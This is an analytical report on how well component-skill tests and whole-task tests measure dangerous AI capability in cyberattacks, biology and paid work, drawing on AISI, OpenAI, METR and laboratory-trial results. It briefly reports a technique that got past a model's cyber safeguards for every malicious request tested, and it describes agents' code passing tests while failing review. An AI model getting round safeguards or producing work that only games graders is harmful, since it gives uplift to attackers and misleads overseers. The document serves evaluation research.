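A component-skill test can replace a test of the whole task when the model fails at a skill the dangerous task requires and nobody can supply the missing step. It can also screen for when to run a more expensive test. Microsoft's safety framework uses benchmarks this way, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and includes only those on which the best models typically score below 70%. A score of 70% should not reassure anyone by itself. An agent that succeeded 70% of the time at each of 20 steps would finish fewer than one job in a thousand without retries, but 58% of jobs with three independent tries per step.

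Once a model passes tests of the component skills, more of those tests will not show whether it can plan, carry work from one step to the next and recover from mistakes. A decision that depends on whether the model can do the whole job therefore calls for a whole-task test. A whole-task test is also the better choice from the start if there are many routes to the result, since no fixed list of steps will cover them. In biology, such a test may be a laboratory trial with human participants.

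Scoring a whole task by the steps completed can show both whether an agent succeeded and how close it came. AISI scored The Last Ones this way. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives a weighted score for each part of 46 long computer tasks, and reports the average score alongside the share of tasks completed. Partial progress seems to be related to success. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), which covers agents that use websites, attempts that completed more intermediate goals were more likely to succeed, though the correlation was only moderate.

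Partial scores can make an agent look more capable than it is, however, because easy steps can raise the average without bringing the agent any closer to the result. On the complex tasks in *RoboLab* (2026), a robot-control model earned an average score of 0.44 out of 1 but completed only 13.5% of the tasks. A funder should therefore ask for the full success rate and the number of attempts that reached each step, which shows where attempts stopped.

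If most attempts stop early, testers can add runs that start further along, as Open Philanthropy suggested. On Cooling Tower, for example, runs that began beyond the office network would have tested Mythos Preview on the industrial equipment it never reached. Testers should report these added runs separately from complete attempts, because the added runs show what the agent could do with help, or after it has learned to get past the obstacle on its own.

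## Checking the claim on cyberattacks: single challenges and complete networks

Cybersecurity is a good field for checking whether whole-task tests inform risk judgments better than tests of component skills, because testers have given the same models both kinds. AISI began testing cyber skills in 2023 with questions in a chat window, then added isolated challenges and later simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish.

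### Spring 2026: two tests in rough agreement

Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, the 32-step network. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's April results, averaged 16 and never finished the network. Most of the difference came from three of Mythos Preview's ten runs, which completed all 32 steps. The other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

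OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed soon after. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. It took over The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. GPT-5.5's small lead over Mythos Preview on the challenges means little, since AISI's April report had put Mythos Preview at 73%.

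The two kinds of test rank these models in much the same order. GPT-5.4, which solved about half of the expert challenges, failed to finish The Last Ones in ten attempts. The two models that solved about 70% of the challenges each finished it a few times. Someone who had seen only the challenge scores would have ranked the models correctly, but could not have known that models would begin taking over the whole network at a score somewhere between 52% and 70%.

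Further progress was harder to see on the single challenges than on the complete networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six isolated tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task, a fortieth of what AISI allowed on the networks. The networks still left room for improvement, since a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation that the earlier version had failed to take over, in 3 of 10.

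This modestly supports the claim about information, because the longest challenges could no longer measure further improvement and the networks might still be able to. But AISI could have written harder challenges, so the result partly reflects how difficult each test was.

### How much ten attempts can establish

Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with about 7% to 65%. These ranges overlap heavily, so the two versions of Mythos Preview might be equally good at The Last Ones. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think that it improved, though that result also rests on only ten attempts.

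A tester needs roughly 80 attempts to estimate a success rate near 30% to within about ten percentage points either way. This may be affordable once the network exists. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, 80 attempts would cost about $13,000. A funder who has paid specialists for months of work on a network should hesitate to save money by running only ten attempts.

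Counting steps also gives more information about each attempt. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps in *The Last Ones* are grouped into nine milestones, and the score rises as the model reaches them. An attempt that ends at the seventh milestone therefore scores higher than one that ends at the first.

Neither remedy addresses the other shortage, the small number of networks. Eighty attempts on The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but they would be weak evidence of how a model would do against a company with different software and weaknesses. For judging performance on other networks, AISI had a sample of two in the spring, and running those two more often would not have enlarged it.

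### Zero Energy and its conditions

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They received that objective and a machine with network access, but no login details.

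GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's last run, so it completed 11 instead of 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The small samples are less of a problem here because 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate no lower than about 74%, and 11 in 11 with a rate no lower than about 72%. If the interrupted run were counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's lower bound would still be about 62%.

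What the runs establish depends on the conditions:

- The network had automated protection software, but no security staff and no person or AI system responding to an intrusion.
- A fault in the network's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines meant to stand in the way.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. It also had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real companies accumulate.

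AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off. This is reasonable for measuring what a model could do in the wrong hands, but the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Safeguards can also fail. dig.watch reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a single technique that got past them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

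The configuration fault is more of a problem because it made the task easier than its designers intended. The fault was in the network, so it probably helped all three models and does not easily explain why one of them always failed. But it weakens the conclusion that the two newer models could have broken in from the intended starting point. Rerunning them on a corrected network would show whether they could, and a funder could require this as a condition of the grant.

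Other differences from real life make the test harder. For example, the test network has no old systems, so an attacker has fewer neglected weaknesses to exploit. Zorz also notes that AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results.

Supporting software can greatly affect how well a model performs. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. At first only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap piece of supporting software then closed the gap between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy in AISI's set-up therefore do not rule out success with better tools.

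### How far each test separated the new model from the old

In September, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three collections of tests. Irregular's "atomic" challenges are narrow, isolated tasks. CyScenarioBench consists of ten multi-stage attacks in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from failures. In FrontierCyber, the model must pursue a security objective against real software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route.

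*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran itself. Two are useful here because they test component skills and were still difficult for the older model. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Sandbox Bench has 22 capture-the-flag challenges, each aimed at a single piece of software, and 21 of them involve a previously unknown flaw.

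| Test | Kind of test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic: evading detection | Isolated challenges | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
| Atomic: network attacks | Isolated challenges | Irregular | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | Isolated challenges | Irregular | 85% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four tries | Isolated challenges | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
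| Sandbox Bench | Isolated challenges | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Real systems | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage attacks | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | Complete network | AISI | None | 11 of 11 |

On their own, Irregular's results fit the claim about information well. The models performed almost equally on the isolated challenges, but success on the multi-stage attacks and on the real systems more than doubled between models, and Zero Energy separated them completely.

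Sandbox Bench doesn't fit the claim. It is clearly a component-skill test, since the model is given one program and has to find a hidden piece of text, yet the newer model solved ten times as many challenges. SRE-Bench also showed a gap of 30 percentage points. A test separates two models best when it is too hard for the older one but not for the newer one, and that can be true of an isolated challenge as easily as of a network. Most of Irregular's atomic challenges had become too easy to separate the models.

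Small gaps near the top of a scale can still matter, since an agent that fails 6% of its steps will often fail a long job. The change from 94% to 100% on network attacks may be part of the reason GPT-6 Astra could finish Zero Energy, but nobody could have predicted from the scores that it would.

AISI was also somewhat lucky with the difficulty of Zero Energy. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". If it had, all three models would have failed, and the most elaborate test in the table would not have distinguished between them.

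Predicting difficulty is hard for other testers too. Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. If the labels had matched the difficulty the models faced, both models' solve rates should have fallen from each level to the next. Only the "elite" level matched its label, since neither model solved any of its seven challenges.

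The evasion result is important even though the difference is only one point. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once and always succeeded in the other two categories, so the two it never solved must both have been evasion challenges. Its 52% success rate on evasion is therefore partly due to challenges it failed on every attempt, and more attempts would not necessarily have helped. Zero Energy also tested evasion only lightly, because nobody was there to respond to an alarm. The isolated challenges give a reason to doubt that a company with a good security team would be as exposed as that network, which an official who saw only the network result might assume. However, a handful of challenges cannot establish how the model would fare against real defenders.

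### What the "Critical" rating rested on

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets levels of capability that require stronger protections. A model reaches "Critical", the top level in cybersecurity, if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

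The second condition describes a whole-task test much like Zero Energy. An AI can meet the first condition by breaking into one product after another, without attacking a complete network.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal test results from the previous few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and disclosed that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

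Most of the published evidence concerned single targets. OpenAI used four public and two internal benchmarks, in which each task involves one program or one flaw. They included ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%, and a refreshed version that OpenAI made because it suspected contamination. OpenAI had already retired its older capture-the-flag collection because models had reached the top of its scoring range.

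The most persuasive evidence came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours.

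These count as whole-task tests for some jobs but not others. Developing a working attack from a browser's source code is the entire job of a specialist who looks for software flaws, but only one step for a criminal who wants a company's research data. The tests were as realistic as Open Philanthropy asked for, and success on them would have serious consequences, but they did not cover an attack on an organisation.

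CyScenarioBench came closer to that, and its results were among the evidence in the system card. But not all of Irregular's findings support the rating, because it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This need not contradict OpenAI's experts, who chose different targets and let Astra use up to 64 helper agents at once. It does mean that "hardened", a term both conditions for the rating depend on, covers targets of very different strength.

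Nothing in the published record shows that Zero Energy played a part in the original decision. AISI reported the result on 1 December, three months after OpenAI had confirmed the rating for GPT-6 Astra. According to Constantin, AISI spent four days in November testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, shortly before OpenAI launched it. The test may have come in time to inform that model's rating, but OpenAI had already placed the previous model at the same level. AISI presented the results as support for OpenAI's judgment.

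Results on the earlier networks did give some warning, but only about weakly defended targets, while the Critical level concerns strongly defended ones. When Mythos Preview first took over The Last Ones in April, four months before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, AISI concluded that models could attack small, weakly defended networks without guidance. It added that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

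In this case, the tests that changed a developer's behaviour were mostly difficult tests of single targets. They were available when the model was ready, and they were enough to meet one of the two conditions. A test on a complete, well-protected network would have been valuable in August, when OpenAI was unsure and spent more than three weeks collecting evidence. But Zero Energy took five months, so someone would have had to start work on such a network in early spring, before Mythos Preview had completed the easier one.

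The whole-task result influenced a different audience. Zorz reports that after AISI published it, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A manager deciding how much to spend on security can learn more from "the model took over a company network every time" than from a score on reverse engineering. A funder should therefore ask who would act on a proposed test's results and by when. A developer that must decide within weeks whether to restrict a model needs a test that already exists, whereas public advice can still be useful some months after a model appears.

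### From no successes to all of them

Open Philanthropy had hoped scores would rise gradually, giving people time to react, but the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the abruptness may come from the test, because small improvements at each step compound over a long attack. A single network also has only one level of difficulty, so once a model can handle it comfortably, every run succeeds. On CyScenarioBench, which has ten scenarios of varying difficulty, the score rose from 27% to 59% between the same two models.

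AISI does have a gradual scale, but built it from isolated challenges. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, so a reader of both estimates would have known before April that progress was speeding up. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend as well.

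AISI could not calculate such a trend from its networks because it had only two. But its single challenges were also becoming too easy for the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and these models succeed so often that AISI can calculate a length for them only by limiting their token budgets. The figures are useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but they understate what the newest ones can do.

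Testers can measure progress on a network more gradually if they record more than success or failure. Before any model completes the attack, they can count steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, a sign that models were getting deep into the attack before any of them completed it. Once models succeed, time and cost continue to change after the success rate has stopped changing. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to take over Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same success rate, needed 15.4 hours and $168. Cost matters to risk because it affects how many attackers can afford to try and how many companies each of them can attack.

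A set of networks at several levels of difficulty would probably give better warning than one network built to be as hard as possible, though it would cost more. The FrontierCyber results are a reason to set the levels by running existing models on the networks rather than relying on experts' predictions, which may be wrong. The networks would measure progress only against undefended targets until testers add defenders who respond, which AISI has said it intends to do.

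## Checking the claim on biology: exam questions and laboratory work

In the cyberattack tests, the model did all the work itself. A person would still have to do laboratory work to cause harm with biology, so a model's knowledge matters only if it helps somebody succeed there. Testers can check the knowledge with inexpensive exam questions, but to check the help they need volunteers, a laboratory and months of preparation. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than with the resources they already had. If exam scores predicted uplift well, the laboratory test would be unnecessary, so biology is a good place to check the claim about information.

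### What the exam questions showed

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its expert-written questions are about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. In the multiple-choice version, each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out every true one. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get only about 26% of six-statement questions right (0.8⁶), so a low score does not necessarily mean poor knowledge.

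In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. They could look things up but not consult colleagues or AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them.

Scores have risen slowly since. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November 2025. SecureBio later found that an unreleased model beat every other model it had tested. The VCT can still measure progress, but its scores are no longer very reassuring. METR (2026) points out that developers used to rule out danger partly by showing that models did worse than experts, which is no longer true on most biology benchmarks.

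Safeguards can also distort scores. On two related tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions but did better than the unreleased model on those they answered. A funder should ask how a proposed test will score refusals, because a low score could mean that a model refused questions it could have answered correctly.

A model's score does not show that a beginner could use the model effectively. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that beginners taking the VCT averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. This comparison comes from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. The study's headline result, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of tasks, is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly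 three and a half times.

### What happened in the laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran its laboratory trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of three funders, none of which had authority over the design.

The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, were randomly split into a group of 77 with AI and a group of 76 with only the internet. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with safety filters off. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended.

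The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. Hong and colleagues also measured success at each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
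| Producing the stand-in virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. In that subset, 79.7% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

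AI probably helped a little. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial tested separate tasks rather than one continuous project. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and they simplified the DNA task. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that participants could have completed a real project alone. The researchers lowered the threshold for success at the virus task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI.

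### What each result implied about risk

The VCT study and the laboratory trial gave novices much the same models, so differences between the models cannot explain most of the gap in results. In mid-2025, an official who had seen only the exam scores could reasonably have concluded that lack of expertise was no longer much of an obstacle, because anyone could consult a system that outscored most virologists. An official who had seen only the trial would have concluded that most beginners fail with or without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help people much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

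Experts who knew how well models did on exams also overestimated how well participants in the trial would do. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Exam scores cannot be the only reason for the error, because the forecast was also too high for the group without AI. METR reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

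This supports the claim about information more strongly than the cybersecurity results did, because the exam and the trial gave conflicting results and the trial measured something closer to the harm. However, a different exam might have been a better guide. In the novice study, experts outscored AI-assisted beginners on only one of the four tests that compared them, which was in molecular biology. DNA assembly, which belongs to the same field, was the only one of the five laboratory tasks at which the AI group did worse. One match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check that an exam covers the skills the dangerous job requires.

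### How far the trial's result reaches

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial still makes the 15-point gain in the forecast unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better. But the AI group's true success rate could have been as much as 2.6 times the internet group's. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not make most novices competent, but it cannot rule out that AI doubled the small number who would succeed. Such a doubling could matter a great deal if thousands of people might attempt an attack.

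Participants may also have used AI badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. In the novice study, models working alone often outscored the people using them. But participants who used AI more in the laboratory were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis, so more practice with AI might not have changed the result.

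In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give the best reason to expect a different result today. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the DNA task by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, a reasoning problem that a model might be expected to solve. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made the right request. But many had asked for several options and later used the wrong ones.

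According to the notebooks, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, though people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Poor technique was not the only reason for failure, because the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written requests.

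SecureBio helped create the VCT, so it has a stake in tests of knowledge, but supporters of either kind of test can use this finding. A few questions about choosing materials would have exposed the models' weakness with very little effort, and testers could put the same questions to every new model. But the researchers learned which questions mattered by studying how people failed in a laboratory.

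Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Practical work still seems to be an obstacle. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

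*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) nonetheless warns against relying on inexperience for protection, arguing that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, but only 12% produced the stand-in virus.

A trial of novices also reveals little about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may lack only specialist advice. An exam could be a better guide to how much AI would help them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, its own biologists judged that the model gave experts meaningful help with tasks that could serve harmful ends, though it still needed human input. METR wants laboratory trials with experts but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because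 experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

### What developers did with the evidence

The clearest case of such evidence affecting a safeguard came before the Active Site trial. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than earlier models, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* names trials with novices as one of the reasons. The participants worked on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with and without AI, and the trials involved no exam or laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

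The same comparison includes a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. The trial had only eight participants, so it could have detected only an enormous effect, and its result was no reason to withhold protections. A planning exercise covers more of the job than an exam question, and it is much easier for a developer to complete before a release than a laboratory trial.

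METR's account of the Active Site trial doesn't mention any developer changing a safeguard because of the trial. The timing would have made this difficult, since four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR suggests holding large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. It also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

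METR's plan assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after a release. That assumption fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Beam (Reflection AI, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). If a later trial found that such a model gave novices substantial uplift, its developer could not recall the copies already downloaded.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of the digital tests OpenAI has been adding to cover more of a scientist's work. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of unpublished experiments, which also guards against contamination. In another, it develops new methods for computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. All three run on computers, so they don't measure how much the model would help a person doing physical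 laboratory work.

Staff time is a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than price. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. But the trial took four people more than a year. Testers can rerun an exam on every new model, while a new trial needs new participants. A funder who pays for a trial should therefore also pay for someone to analyse the participants' conversations and notebooks, and to turn the mistakes that stopped them into questions for later models.

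## Checking the claim on paid work: passing tests and producing usable work

The biology exams and the laboratory trial differed in so many ways that no single difference explains why their results conflicted. Paid work allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can show the same finished work to two graders. If an automatic grader accepts work that an employer or client would refuse, a high score overstates how much of the work AI can take over.

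### The same code under two graders

In March 2026 METR published such a comparison for software. It showed maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and asked whether they would merge them into the project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

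Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automatic grader. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to find out whether the grader was rejecting good work. The grader had done so on only one of the 27 problems checked.

Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers did not know who or what had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, and METR treated that rate as a perfect score. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

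On this adjusted scale, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap depends on the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 changes and could plausibly be as low as 54%. At 54%, the gap would shrink to about 15 points, which is still large.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, broke something else, or did not properly fix the problem. Poor style might take a few minutes to correct, but a change that doesn't fix the problem shows that the tests missed an error.

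The automatic grader's scores were also a misleading measure of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code, so the benchmark score rose while maintainers accepted few additional changes. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

METR warned against reading the gap as a limit on what the agents could do. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also prevent many of the style problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, describes such instructions for a newer coding benchmark, FrontierCode. The model was told to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and aim for "clean, mergeable code".

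The review conditions were not fully realistic either. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents, but they may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would have raised the baseline. All five models are now old, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would not reliably estimate its merge rate.

SWE-bench Verified problems are also small. The human solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. METR (2025) had earlier reviewed 18 tasks, where the average change was over 500 lines, and concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how agents perform in real projects.

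### From acceptable code to time saved

A change that a maintainer would reject can still be a useful draft, so merge decisions do not show whether AI makes developers faster. A randomised trial published in 2025 tested this directly by having 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. METR, which ran the trial, notes that the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. It thinks the gap between passing tests and having code accepted for merging makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

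A follow-up with newer tools began later in 2025 and suggested a speed-up, but the results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others withheld tasks they were unwilling to do without it. If AI helped most on those tasks, the follow-up underestimated the benefit.

The first trial is good evidence against relying on developers' own estimates of time saved, but poor evidence about current tools. The follow-up suggests that repeating the trial will be difficult, so a funder who wants a new one should ask how the researchers will recruit people willing to give up AI for half their work.

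Both trials also measured assistance, because a person remained responsible for every task. A test of automation has to give the agent the whole job.

### Two tests of complete paid work

OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its designers began with the nine industries that contribute most to US output, then picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. Professionals needed about seven hours per task on average.

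Other experts then compare the AI system's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. The usual headline figure is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best model won or tied on just under half of the tasks. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model.

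The other test, introduced by Mazeika (2025) in *Remote Labor Index*, uses real freelance commissions that range from architecture and product design to animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with what the paid freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

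The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest rates as 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 also circulates. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The latest results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

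Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In the latest, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. But more time and software alone did not produce high scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers first improved the set-up.

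If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), well above the average fee of $600. Actual spending was probably lower, because the testers chose a limit that most projects would not reach. But a client would also have to pay someone to identify the roughly one project in six that was acceptable.

### Why the same model scores 85% on one and 6% on the other

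GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. An official might expect rapid job losses after seeing only the first figure, or dismiss the subject for years after seeing only the second.

The scoring rules don't explain the difference, because both tests ask people whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham compare the two with a third test, APEX-Agents, which helps to narrow down the cause:

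| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where tasks come from | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them, then made them harder for AI | Freelancers had completed them for clients |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
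| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Grader | Human experts | An AI model with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

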